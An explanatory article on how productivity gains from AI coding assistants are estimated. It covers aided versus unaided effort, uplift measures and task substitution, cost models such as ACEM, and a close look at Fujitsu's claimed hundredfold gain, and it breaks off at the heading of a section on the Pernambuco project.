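# Measuring productivity gains from AI coding assistants: how the effort a project would have needed without AI is estimated

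## What a claimed productivity gain compares

AI coding assistants are programs that write, explain and test code at a developer's request. People usually state the gain from using one by comparing the work a software project took with AI to the larger amount it would have taken without AI. For example, six students at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil used AI to build a chat assistant that helps programmers find their way around unfamiliar code. In *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI*, Neves, Gama and Garcia (2026) report that the students logged 35.2 hours of work and estimate that professionals without AI would have needed 329. Other claims give only the ratio of the two amounts. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) estimates that his team at OpenAI built an internal product in "about 1/10th the time" that writing the code by hand would have taken.

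The tools behind such claims have changed quickly. GitHub Copilot reached large companies in January 2023 and mainly suggested lines or whole functions inside the code editor. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studied it across 5,414 firms. Coding agents, which spread in 2025, take on entire tasks. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model running in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. It estimates that 22% to 29% of 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub had adopted agents by February 2026.

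Engineering managers use productivity figures to decide how much to spend on AI coding tools and, sometimes, how many people to employ. Shore, in *Are You Getting Your Money's Worth from AI?*, describes a chief information officer with 170 people who measured a 2.1-fold increase in productivity, while his heaviest AI users each spent $21,000 a month on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill. Corporate buyers also need to justify the purchase, since in large firms legal, security and purchasing staff must approve a coding tool before developers can install it. Researchers also use these figures to track whether AI is speeding up AI research. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, which evaluates AI systems, starts from a report by the AI company Anthropic that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and asks how much more research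 that implies.

### Aided and unaided effort

*Aided effort* is the human working time that people actually spent on a project with AI tools. It covers the team's whole job, from design to release, and therefore includes the hours that go into instructing the AI, reviewing its code and repairing its mistakes. *Unaided effort* is the human working time that the same result would have needed without AI. The *efficiency ratio* relates them:

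efficiency ratio = unaided effort / aided effort

For the Pernambuco project this is 329 / 35.2, or about 9.3.

Nobody logged the 329 hours, because nobody worked them. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) describes the general problem. The effect of a treatment on a unit, such as a patient or a plot of land, is the difference between that unit's outcome with the treatment and its outcome without it. An observer can see only one of the two outcomes, which Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Here the unit is a software project, the treatment is the use of AI, and the outcome is hours of work. Productivity claims use the ratio of the two outcomes instead of the difference, but the hours the project would have taken without AI are still unobserved.

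A team cannot simply build the software twice, once with AI and once without. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of 49 real change requests, reports that making parallel changes to code in live use "is not feasible". Even if it were feasible, the first build would affect the second. Holland accepts that an experimenter can sometimes expose one unit to both conditions in turn, as when someone flicks a light switch off and on, but only if the first exposure does not alter the response to the next. Developers who have built a billing system once know where the hard parts are, so their next attempt will go faster with or without AI. A fresh team avoids this problem but brings its own skills and habits, so its hours belong to a different unit.

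Holland saw two general approaches. An investigator may assume that units are similar enough for one to stand in for another, or may estimate an average effect over a population in which only some units receive the treatment, rather than the effect on a single unit. Both approaches depend on assumptions that the investigator usually cannot test. AI adds a further complication because "without AI" can refer to more than one alternative. For example, METR (2026) separates the gain on tasks people would have done anyway from the gain on tasks they chose once AI was available.

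### Effort, calendar time, money and output

When people say AI made a project faster or cheaper, they may be referring to effort or to some other quantity. Lopopolo's post refers to several: a tenth of the time, five calendar months, 3.5 pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer per day, and a goal of raising engineering velocity "by orders of magnitude". These quantities can change by different factors.

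In an invented example, a firm estimates that a billing system would take four developers five months of full-time work at $60 an hour, and would have 30,400 lines of code. Instead, one developer with a coding agent finishes it in four months. The AI tools cost $9,120, and the code does the same job in 48,640 lines.

| Quantity | Estimated without AI | Recorded with AI | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
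| Effort | 3,040 hours | 608 hours | 5 times |
| Calendar time | 5 months | 4 months | 1.25 times |
| Money | $182,400 | $45,600 | 4 times |
| Lines of code per hour | 10 | 80 | 8 times |

The efficiency ratio is 5. Someone who wanted an impressive number could quote 8, and a customer waiting for the system would notice 1.25.

Estimators measure effort in *person-months*, separately from calendar time. A person-month is one person's working time for a month. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), the reference for a widely used estimation formula, sets it at 152 hours, excluding holidays, vacations and weekends. The manual's example project takes 50 person-months over an 11-month schedule, which implies four or five people working at once. People who build software in their spare time often spread a small amount of effort over a longer period.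 The developer in *Jas* (2026), for example, worked an estimated 120 to 160 evening hours, about one person-month, over seven weeks. Users of COCOMO II may change the 152-hour convention, so an analyst comparing two efforts needs to convert both at the same rate. If unaided effort is in months of 152 hours and aided effort is in months of 160, the efficiency ratio will be about 5% too high.

Calendar time also falls by proportionally less than effort. In the COCOMO II equations, an average project of 100,000 lines needs 587 person-months and takes about 30 months. With a tenth of that effort, the same schedule equation gives about 14 months, so a tenfold reduction in effort roughly halves the schedule. The equation is based on 161 projects from before AI assistants existed and may be inaccurate for a developer using several agents, but it is still a reason not to assume that a project needing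 a tenth of the effort will finish in a tenth of the time.

A comparison of costs also depends on wages and tool prices. The traditional method multiplies person-months by an average labour cost, and El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, points out that the older estimation models don't account for the cost of running AI. In the Pernambuco project, the cost ratio of 9.9 is close to the effort ratio of 9.3 partly by chance. Neves and colleagues priced the students' hours at $6.67 and the hypothetical professionals' hours at an average of about $9.13, which on its own would raise the cost ratio to nearly 13, but $69 in tool fees brings it back down. In *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), where one developer replaced a team of four, cost fell by more than 85%, a factor of almost seven. When tools are expensive, the saving in cost can be smaller than the saving in effort. Shore imagines a firm that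 doubles its output per person but has to cut half its staff to pay for tokens, which leaves its total output unchanged.

Output per hour matches the efficiency ratio only when the output is the same in both cases and AI doesn't affect the unit of counting. AI does affect lines of code. Kwa cites a METR trial in which developers' completed changes contained somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines when they could use AI. Code is also only part of what a researcher produces. To convert an eightfold increase in code into a gain in research output, Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In a standard economic model of production, total output then rises by a factor of 8 to the power 0.5, or about 2.8. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4,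 and a version of the model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code gives between 1.8 and 2.1. The estimates range from 8 to about 2 because they measure different quantities and make different assumptions, while the underlying data stay the same. Kwa presents this analysis as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

Self-reports show a similar gap. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. METR advises AI companies that track their own acceleration to define the metric carefully before surveying people about it.

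### Ratios and percentages

Some authors report a ratio and others a percentage reduction in effort. The conversion is simple:

reduction = 1 − 1 / ratio

A ratio of 2 is a 50% reduction in time, a ratio of 10 is a 90% reduction, and a ratio of 20 is a 95% reduction. Phrases such as "50% faster" are best avoided because they can mean either that the work takes half the time (a ratio of 2) or that 50% more work gets done per hour (a ratio of 1.5).

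The two scales behave very differently near the top. Suppose a project would have needed 1,000 hours of work without AI, and the team later finds that it forgot to log 20 hours of its own work.

| Ratio as first reported | Reduction | Aided effort | Ratio with 20 more hours | Corrected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 500 hours | 1.9 | 48% |
| 5 | 80% | 200 hours | 4.5 | 78% |
| 10 | 90% | 100 hours | 8.3 | 88% |
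| 20 | 95% | 50 hours | 14.3 | 93% |

The correction is two percentage points in every row, but it barely changes a ratio of 2 and cuts a ratio of 20 by more than a quarter. Aided effort is the denominator, and it is small when the ratio is high, so a few missing hours are a large share of it. An error of one percentage point changes the ratio by about the ratio squared divided by 100: 0.04 at a ratio of 2, 1 at a ratio of 10, and 4 at a ratio of 20. If the Pernambuco students had left ten hours unlogged, counting those hours would cut their ratio from 9.3 to 7.3.

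An error in unaided effort, by contrast, changes the ratio by the same proportion at any level, so an estimate that is 30% too high makes the ratio 30% too high. This can be hard to see in the percentage reduction. If the professionals had needed 250 hours instead of 329, the Pernambuco ratio would be 7.1, but the reduction would only fall from 89% to 86%.

When a reported reduction is close to 100%, the ratio is almost meaningless because a small change in the percentage shifts it so much. *From Code to Requirements* (2026), on software that recovers business rules from existing programs, reports a 99.4% reduction in generation time against a modelled manual baseline. That is a ratio of 167, but it would be 143 at 99.3% and 200 at 99.5%. The paper also compares a machine's running time with human labour, so the result is not an efficiency ratio in the sense used here, which counts human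 hours on both sides.

Large ratios also mislead because people tend to overestimate the time saved by speeding up work that is already fast. In *Cognitive bias and attitude distortion of a priority decision*, Svenson, Lindholm Öjmyr and colleagues (2022) asked 204 students which of two equally busy emergency rooms should get an upgrade to save the most doctors' time. The upgrade would raise the number of patients each doctor treats in ten hours from 15 to 30 in one room and from 25 to 55 in the other. Going from 15 to 30 saves about 50% more time, but 78% of the participants chose wrongly. Part of the error came from attitudes to private health care, which the experimenters built into the question. The same arithmetic applies to coding tools. On a project that would take 1,000 hours without AI, going from a ratio of 1 to a ratio of 2 saves 500 hours, while going from 10 to 20 saves 50.

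### Where the figure for unaided effort comes from

The *baseline* is whatever an analyst uses to estimate unaided effort. An analyst can measure the size of the finished software and convert it into hours with rates or formulas drawn from past projects. Size can mean lines of code, or function points, which count what a system does for its users regardless of how the code is written. A team can also use the hours from a comparable project it completed before it had AI. Often the developers themselves judge how long the work would have taken, and some researchers now ask a language model for that estimate. Randomised trials compare tasks on which developers may use AI with a control group of tasks on which they may not. Studies of company records compare many teams or firms that adopted the tools at different times or not at all. Both kinds of study follow Holland's approach of averaging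 over a population, so they estimate an effect for a group, not the unaided effort of any one project in it. Formulas, earlier projects and personal judgement do give an estimate for an individual project, but they assume that it would have gone much as past work did.

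## Which version of the project would have existed without AI

To estimate the effort a project would have needed without AI, an analyst has to decide what the team would have been building. Analysts usually assume it would have been the software as delivered. But a team that had to write everything by hand would often have left features out or spent its time on something else. When people do different work because AI has made some kinds of work take less effort, this is called *task substitution*.

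Work that would not have been done without AI seems to be common. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude, the company's AI model, would not have happened otherwise. Their examples included data dashboards, documentation, tests and minor repairs they called "papercuts". The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, counted only work that no one would have done if Claude hadn't. Respondents chose from bands 20 percentage points wide, so the 27% is rough.

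### Three kinds of uplift

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), a short mathematical note that accompanies a METR post, distinguishes three ways to measure uplift, its term for the gain from AI. Old tasks are those a person would do in a typical day without AI. New tasks are those the same person chooses knowing AI is available, even if they don't use it for every task.

uplift on old tasks = hours the old tasks took without AI / hours they take with AI

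uplift on new tasks = hours the new tasks would take without AI / hours they take with AI

uplift in value = value of the new tasks / value of the old tasks

Take an invented engineer with a 40-hour week. With AI, her old tasks take 25 hours, so her uplift on old tasks is 40 / 25, or 1.6. She spends the other 15 hours on dashboards that would have taken 150 hours by hand. Her whole week's output would now need 190 hours without AI, and her uplift on new tasks is 190 / 40, or 4.75. Cunningham and Whitfill show that, under certain assumptions, the gain in value lies somewhere between the two:

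uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Her choices set limits on how much the dashboards can be worth. Before AI, she could have built them by hand in 150 hours but didn't, so they are worth at most 150 hours of her usual work. With AI, she could spend the 15 hours it frees on more of her usual work, which now goes 1.6 times as fast, and finish what used to take 24 hours. She builds the dashboards instead, so they are worth at least that much. Her week used to be worth 40 hours of unaided work and is now worth between 64 and 190, or 1.6 to 4.75 times as much.

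Narrowing the range requires knowing how an engineer values each kind of work. In METR's example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and pull requests, and the day's value is the square root of the product of the two counts. Each item takes an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for a pull request. In a more extreme version, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

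| Example | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests twice as fast | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests five times as fast | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
| Engineer with dashboards | 1.6 | 1.6 to 4.75 | 4.75 |

An analyst's choice of measure matters little when AI speeds up one kind of work modestly, but a great deal at the speed-ups people now claim for coding agents.

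The inequality depends on people dividing their time to get the most value and knowing how much AI speeds up each task. METR points out that people act on the speed-up they perceive, and may use AI on a task partly to learn how to use it. Effects like these could even reverse the inequality. The version with ratios also depends on twice as much of everything being worth twice as much. Suppose the engineer runs out of useful old work after 25 hours and builds dashboards because she has nothing better to do. If the dashboards are worth only four hours of her old work, her gain in value is 44 / 40, or 1.1, well below the supposed minimum of 1.6.

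A developer might also use the time AI saves her to rest. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers across occupations and asked the AI users how their hours and output had changed. The correlation between time saved and change in output was practically zero (0.008), and they conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job. The survey is weak evidence about developers with coding agents, because the savings were small, averaging 3.8% of working time, and workers estimated their own output. But it is a reason not to assume that developers use the hours they save to produce more software.

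### The parallel with price indices

Statisticians have faced the same problem for a century when measuring the cost of living. The hours a task takes correspond to a price, and the working week to a budget. As the National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002) explains, a Laspeyres index compares what the old basket of goods costs at old and new prices, while a Paasche index does the same for the new basket. A cost-of-living index instead compares the cost of maintaining the same standard of living at the two sets of prices, which requires knowing how consumers respond to prices.

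The engineer's old basket now takes 25 / 40 of the hours it would take without AI, and her new basket takes 40 / 190. These ratios are like price indices with hours in place of money, and their reciprocals are the uplifts of 1.6 and 4.75. The economist Konüs proved the corresponding limits for consumer prices in 1924. Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, sets out the proof and adds that when the two indices are close together, their geometric mean is a good approximation to the true index. For METR's two examples, the geometric mean exactly equals the uplift in value because of the formula METR chose for value. For the engineer it would be about 2.8, but her limits are too far apart for that number to mean much.

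Work that nobody would have attempted by hand resembles a new good, and price statisticians also have a method for new goods. In *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, Hausman argues that the right price for the period before a product existed is a "virtual" one, just high enough that nobody would have bought it. For Apple Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal launched in 1989, he estimates a virtual price of about twice the actual price.

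The equivalent for the dashboards is the most hours the engineer would have been willing to spend building them by hand. If that is 30 hours, they are worth at most 30 hours of her old work, even though they would have taken 150, and her gain in value is at most 70 / 40, or 1.75. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, suggests finding such limits by asking people which tasks they would choose with and without AI, or by adding an artificial delay to each task, such as five minutes of CAPTCHA puzzles, and seeing which ones they drop.

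### Cadillac tasks

Cunningham and Whitfill use the term *Cadillac tasks* for work that people would never have done without AI because it took too long, but now do in large quantities because AI makes it quick. The name comes from Cunningham's earlier draft, which compares AI to a price cut that makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota, rather than one that makes all cars cheaper. A buyer who switches from the Toyota to the Cadillac gets a better car, but has not saved the Cadillac's old price.

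Their own example is personal software. One of the two began building apps for himself with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once the model Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working application from a single request. Earlier tools had already reduced the effort such apps took, but not enough to make them worth his time. Work that would once have taken months now took minutes, yet he judged the gain in value to be modest. He had done almost no personal programming before, which suggests he never wanted the apps very much.

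A few hours of work that would have taken much longer by hand can dominate the estimated productivity gain. METR describes an academic who spends four hours of a working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI speeds up nothing else, the week's uplift on new tasks is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9. Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would otherwise take eight hours, which makes him appear to do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day.

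Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers report being two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest, but they do not measure how much of the difference these tasks account for. METR's survey only partly supports this explanation. The median respondent reported a larger gain in speed than in value, but the gap was smaller than the researchers had expected.

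### When a time saving becomes an output gain

Economists often use Hulten's theorem, published in 1978, to convert time savings on particular tasks into a gain in total output. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, state the theorem this way: in an efficient economy, a small productivity gain at one producer raises total productivity in proportion to that producer's sales as a share of GDP. For a single worker, the equivalent is the share of working time spent on a task. If AI makes a developer 1% faster at work that fills half the week, output rises by about 0.5%. An analyst can calculate this without knowing how the tasks affect each other.

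When the savings are large, the analyst needs to know how far one kind of work can replace another, because the share of time spent on each changes as AI speeds up the work. If every feature needs exactly one set of tests, faster testing soon leaves the developer spending nearly all the week on features, and further speed-ups in testing add little. If one kind of work can replace another, the developer shifts towards whatever AI speeds up most, and the gain is larger. The usual formula for larger changes multiplies the share of time by the natural logarithm of the speed-up. It is exact only in the Cobb–Douglas case, where people keep spending the same share of their time on a task however fast it becomes.

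Cunningham calculates how much output increases for different elasticities of substitution, using the shares of time people spent on each task before AI. The elasticity measures how readily people shift towards a task that has become relatively faster.

| Elasticity of substitution | 1.1 times as fast on 50% of working time | 5 times as fast on 10% of working time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 4.8% | 8.7% |
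| 0.5 | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| 1 (constant shares of time) | 4.9% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 10.0% | 400.0% |

For the small speed-up, the gain in output is about 5% unless the tasks are perfect substitutes. For the large one, it could be almost anything. The gain also depends on whether the task's share of the week is measured before or after the speed-up. At an elasticity of 2, if a task fills 10% of the week before becoming five times as fast, output rises by 40%. If it fills 10% afterwards, it filled only about 2% before, and output rises by 8.7%.

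These assumptions affect published forecasts. In November 2025 Anthropic estimated that Claude cut the time needed for the tasks people brought to it by about 80%, a ratio of 5. It then used Hulten's theorem to conclude that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade. In January 2026 Anthropic repeated the calculation with other elasticities. With an elasticity of 0.5, the gain fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 points, and with 1.5 it rose to between 2.2 and 2.6.

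METR's more basic objection is that Anthropic groups conversations into broad categories of work, such as preparing memos and reports, and applies the time saving from the conversations to the whole category. People may be asking Claude for memos they would never have written themselves, while the memos they always had to write take almost as long as before. In that case, the gain in value could be tiny even if the speed-up in the conversations is enormous.

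### Work that no unaided team would have attempted

A ratio of hours can also miss benefits. Some of Anthropic's interviewees used Claude for work outside their expertise. One back-end engineer, who normally worked on the parts of a system that users don't see, built a complex user interface and said of doing it alone: "I would not have been able to do it, definitely not on time." The unaided effort is hard to estimate here. An analyst could count the hours a specialist would have needed, add the months the engineer would have spent learning, or treat the task as impossible, which makes the ratio infinite. None of these numbers measures how useful the interface was.

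Sometimes the benefit is earlier feedback. Another engineer described how a couple of weeks of building, scheduling meetings and revising could become a two-hour working session with colleagues. If they drop a bad design on the first afternoon, there is no record of the work they avoided.

The gain in value can even exceed the uplift on new tasks. Treating that uplift as an upper limit assumes a fifth of the output is worth a fifth as much, which is often untrue of software. A company that has moved a fifth of its customer records to a new system may have nothing it can use. If it can't afford to finish the move without AI, measuring the gain in hours understates it. On a larger scale, Anthropic acknowledges that the big productivity gains from electricity and computing came from reorganising production rather than doing old tasks faster.

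Such claims are hard to verify, however. METR looked closely at seven survey respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on at least two questions. It could see public results of the work for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

### What a whole-project ratio measures

The efficiency ratio of a finished project is its uplift on new tasks. It does not show whether anyone would have paid for the hours the project would have taken without AI. The "time savings factor" in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) is also such a ratio, calculated for work people had already chosen to do with an agent.

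The billing system in the previous section took 608 hours with AI and would have taken 3,040 without it, a ratio of 5. Suppose 108 of the 608 hours went into reporting screens that would have taken 1,040 hours by hand, and that the firm would never have built them if they took that long. Without AI, it would have built only the core system, in 2,000 hours.

| Comparison | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Ratio |
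|---|---|---|---|
| The system as delivered | 3,040 | 608 | 5 |
| The core system only | 2,000 | 500 | 4 |
| What the firm would have spent and did spend | 2,000 | 608 | 3.3 |

All three ratios are correct. But a manager who takes the ratio of 5 to mean that the firm saved 2,432 hours overestimates the saving, because the firm would have spent only 1,392 more hours without AI. The reporting screens may well be worth having, but their value depends on how people use them, not on the 1,040 hours.

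If a contract or a regulation had fixed the features in advance, there would be no optional screens and the three ratios would be the same. On other projects, the team has to separate the features it would have built anyway from the ones it added because AI made them easy to build. This is easiest before the work starts, while the team still has a practical reason to consider the budget for a version without AI.

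## Counting the effort and cost of a project built with AI

A team can log its effort on an AI-assisted project as it works, but a log kept for a course or for billing may cover only part of the job.

### What to count

With a coding agent, developers write less code and spend more time describing what they want and checking the result. El-Ramly cites a 2026 study by Alaswad and colleagues, who had 22 developers complete 110 real tasks with language models. In that study, effort depended more on checking and manual correction than on the size of the task or the amount of code. Much of this work is not visible in the finished program.

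| Work | What to count | How a log can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Deciding what to build and writing it down, including notes meant only for the AI | It happens before anyone opens the coding tool |
| Prompting | Giving instructions and answering the agent's questions | Each interruption seems too short to record |
| Review | Reading the code, running it and checking the tests | Someone outside the team does it |
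| Correction | Repairing code by hand or directing the agent to repair it | The team files it as a separate bug fix |
| Failed attempts | Hours spent on versions the team threw away | Nothing remains in the finished code |
| Tool set-up | Configuring the agent and preparing the documents it needs | It happens once, before the project starts |
| Waiting | Time when the developer can't usefully do anything else | It looks like a break |
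| Maintenance | Fixes and changes up to a stated date after release | The team calculates its ratio at release |

Failed attempts can add to the effort a project takes with AI. In the Pernambuco project, Neves and colleagues found that features built straight from a prompt needed significantly more rework than features with a written design. During long sessions, the agent also lost track of earlier context without warning, then explored the same files again or contradicted earlier decisions. Any time the students spent noticing these problems and redirecting the agent counts as aided effort.

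Whole projects fail too. Suppose a developer using AI spends 100 hours on each of three projects and finishes only one, which would have taken 1,000 hours without AI. The ratio of hours needed without AI to hours spent is 10 for the finished project, but 3.3 when all 300 hours are counted. Teams without AI also abandon projects, so a fair comparison would include failures on both sides.

Tool set-up often serves several projects, in which case each project's effort should include a share of the set-up time. If a team spends 60 hours preparing documentation for an agent and uses it on six projects, it should add ten hours to each.

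Maintenance can change the ratio even when AI-written code is no harder to maintain. Suppose a project took 100 hours with AI and would have taken 1,000 without it, a ratio of 10. If it then needs 200 hours of maintenance either way, the ratio over its whole life falls to 1,200 / 300, or 4. If AI speeds up the maintenance tenfold as well, the ratio stays at 10. An analyst can reasonably count effort only up to release, if the estimate for the project without AI also stops there.

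### Parallel agents, commit histories and machine time

Time spent waiting for an agent counts as effort if the developer has nothing else to do. If she works on another project while she waits, that time counts toward the other project, and the accounting gets harder. For example, a developer might spend an eight-hour day supervising four agents on four projects, each of which would have taken 40 hours by hand.

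| What she logs for each project | Hours per project | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The whole day | 8 | 5 |
| An equal share of the day | 2 | 20 |
| Only the time she spent typing prompts | 1/3 | 120 |

Together the projects would have needed 160 hours and took her eight, so the correct average speedup is 20. Splitting her hours equally may still be wrong for any one project, since a single stuck agent can take up half the day. But the hours counted for all the projects should add up to the hours she worked, including the time she spent remembering what each agent was doing.

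When nobody kept a log, an analyst may try to reconstruct the hours from commits, the time-stamped sets of changes that developers save. One rule treats any gap of less than two hours between commits as continuous work. This was always rough, and AI agents make it less accurate because they can commit code unattended. If a developer works from 9:00 to 12:00, commits at 11:00 and 12:00, and leaves an agent to commit every half hour until 18:00, the rule gives seven hours, though she worked only three. If she spends the next day correcting a failed attempt and then deletes it without committing anything, the rule gives zero. There is no reason to expect such overcounts and undercounts to cancel out.

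An agent's running time is also a poor measure of human effort. A six-hour overnight run may need no human attention, while a ten-minute run can produce code that takes a day to review. Running time matters mainly to someone waiting for the result, though it can also affect how much the run costs.

### What the AI costs

Teams that want a cost ratio also have to price the AI. The Agentic Cost Estimation Model, or ACEM, which El-Ramly published in August 2026, adds up three amounts:

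total cost = language-model cost + human oversight cost + infrastructure cost

Infrastructure means the computing needed to coordinate the agents, run their code in isolation and store the results. The language-model cost starts with the tokens each task should need, at the supplier's price, and then applies two corrections:

revision factor = 1 + rejection rate × extra attempts per rejected output

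context factor = 1 + α × position in the sequence of tasks

The revision factor covers the tokens agents use to redo rejected work. The context factor accounts for the extra tokens used by later tasks, because an agent usually rereads a growing record of its earlier work. Position runs from just above 0 for the first task to 1 for the last, and α is the largest proportional increase. Human oversight is review time plus expected rework, which is the rejection rate multiplied by the hours needed to deal with a rejected output.

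El-Ramly works through two hypothetical tasks and leaves out infrastructure to keep the arithmetic simple. One is a form field that checks what the user types, and the other is a complex feature spread over many files.

| | Form field | Complex feature |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs rejected | 15% | 45% |
| Language-model cost | $0.38 | $35.48 |
| Review time | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Expected rework | 3 minutes | 1 hour 21 minutes |
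| Hourly wage | $30 | $50 |
| Human cost | $6.51 | $117.50 |
| Total | $6.89 | $152.98 |

(El-Ramly gives $6.93 for the first total, but the parts add up to $6.89.) For the complex feature, the tokens would have cost $14 without retries or growing context. Including these multiplies the token cost by about 2.5, but human labor still makes up more than three-quarters of the total.

All of ACEM's inputs are assumptions, and nobody has yet calibrated the model on real projects. It is more useful as a checklist than as a source of numbers, though an incomplete one. El-Ramly acknowledges that it does not cost planning and architecture separately, leaves out dividing a project into tasks, and assumes that agents work one after another. The omitted effort can easily exceed the effort the model counts. If someone spends half an hour specifying the form field, the human time rises from 13 minutes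 to 43.

Spending on AI coding tools varies widely. El-Ramly cites Anthropic's figure of about $13 per developer per active day for typical use of Claude Code, and a Gartner survey in which roughly 6% of technology leaders reported spending more than $2,000 per developer per month. He also cites Bai and colleagues, who found that one run of a task could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task. A team should therefore take its AI costs from actual bills, and be wary of using one project's bill to predict the next.

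### Fujitsu's hundredfold claim

In February 2026 the Japanese technology company Fujitsu (2026) announced a platform of AI agents that modifies existing software when laws and regulations change. It planned to use the platform on all 67 of its medical and government software packages. In a trial based on Japan's 2024 revision of medical fees, the platform completed one of about 300 change requests in four hours. Fujitsu said this request would have taken three person-months by conventional methods, and reported a 100-fold gain in productivity.

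At 152 hours per person-month, three person-months are 456 hours, and dividing that by 4 hours gives a gain of 114 times. At 160 hours per person-month, the gain would be 120 times, so the figure of 100 is a round number. Fujitsu's launch slides, *システム開発を変革する AIドリブン開発基盤* (2026), give the gain as "about" 100 times on one page and "up to" 100 times on another.

The four hours seem to be machine time. At Fujitsu's *Briefing on AI-Driven Software Development for Media, Analysts and Investors* (2026), a questioner asked how much of the time involved humans. Izuru Kokubu of Fujitsu Japan replied that nobody took part in the demonstrated work, but that people had to spend considerable time preparing the system beforehand and more time auditing the logs and design documents afterwards. He could not yet give a precise figure. The ratio of 114 therefore compares human effort with a machine's running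 time. Comparing elapsed time would require the original schedule. If three people would have done the job in a month, for example, the ratio would be 152 working hours to four, or 38.

The human work outside the four hours could be substantial. Hideto Okada, Fujitsu's head of AI strategy, said at the briefing that experts who have read more than 700 pages of requirements and regulations compare their own answers with the AI's before anything goes to a customer. This repeats some of the analysis that the platform is supposed to automate. Fujitsu promises "minimal human intervention" on its product page, *AI-Driven Software Development Platform*, but no human intervention in its press release.

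Preparation took a year, according to Okada's answer in Fujitsu's *AI ドリブン開発に関する説明会 質疑応答議事録* (2026), the Japanese minutes of the briefing. The AI produced wrong answers when the team gave it hundreds of change requests from the 2024 revision. In one case, it could not find which parts of the system to change because no document showed how certain files depended on each other. Experts had to find the gap and fill it by hand. Okada said that preparation would have to take about three months to be affordable for business use.

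These hours could matter a lot. In a hypothetical project, five people spend the year on preparation (60 person-months, or 9,120 hours), and an audit takes two working days (15.2 hours).

| How the preparation is shared | Human hours per change request | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out and count only the audit | 15.2 | 30 |
| Across 600 requests, in two fee revisions | 30.4 | 15 |
| Across 300 requests, in one fee revision | 45.6 | 10 |
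| Charge it all to the one reported request | 9,135.2 | 0.05 |

The last row is unfair to Fujitsu, which built the platform to use repeatedly. But the ratio for human effort would be 114 only if the people involved spent a total of four hours on each request, including that request's share of the preparation time.

The source of the three person-months is also unclear. Fujitsu's release says the change "would have taken" that long, which sounds like an estimate. Fujitsu's *Rewriting the rules of software development* (2026), an article from the same day, refers to "tasks" rather than one change and says they "once required" three person-months, which sounds like a record. Fujitsu may well have a record, since its engineers presumably updated the software for the 2024 revision at the time. A record would be better evidence than most projects have, because it would show how much effort nearly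 the same result took without AI.

The second attempt would still have benefited from the first. Fujitsu's slides describe comparing the AI's output with past modifications, which were treated as correct answers, and adjusting the prompts and documents to reduce the differences. The reported change request came from the same revision that the team used in preparation, and may have been one of those examples. The four hours may therefore show how fast the platform can repeat a change after engineers have used the correct answers to tune it. The two figures also need to cover the same stages of work. The platform stops after integration testing, which checks that the parts of a system work together, and leaves out system testing and release. If the three person-months include those stages, the comparison favours AI.

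A single change request cannot show how the platform performs on the other 299 or so. Companies tend to announce their best results, and this request may have been unusually suitable. Failures would also lower the overall ratio quickly. If all the requests were the same size and people did by hand whatever the platform could not complete, a ratio of 114 on half of the requests would give an overall ratio of just under 2. If the platform completed 90% of them at that ratio, the overall ratio would be 9.3, and at 99% it would be about 54.

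The 2026 fee revision should be a better test, since its answers were not available in advance. Fujitsu had been using the platform on it since January, and Kokubu said the company was measuring how long the work took and expected to share the results later. In July, at Fujitsu's *FY 2026 First Quarter Financial Results Briefing for Analysts* (2026), chief financial officer Takeshi Isobe said AI-driven development accounted for about 2 to 3 billion yen of a 7.8 billion yen rise in that quarter's gross profit at Service Solutions, the segment that includes systems integration and software packages. He called the amount "not that significant" so far. He also described a programme to shorten development processes on selected projects by 10% to 50%. If those percentages refer to effort, the ratios are between 1.1 and 2. That month Fujitsu (2026) also launched a separate AI service for modernising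 old systems, which it said could shorten migrations by about 40%, a ratio of 1.7 in calendar time. These figures cover different kinds of work and do not refute the hundredfold claim for one change, but they are a better guide to what Fujitsu expected from AI on ordinary projects.

### The Pernambuco project and its correction

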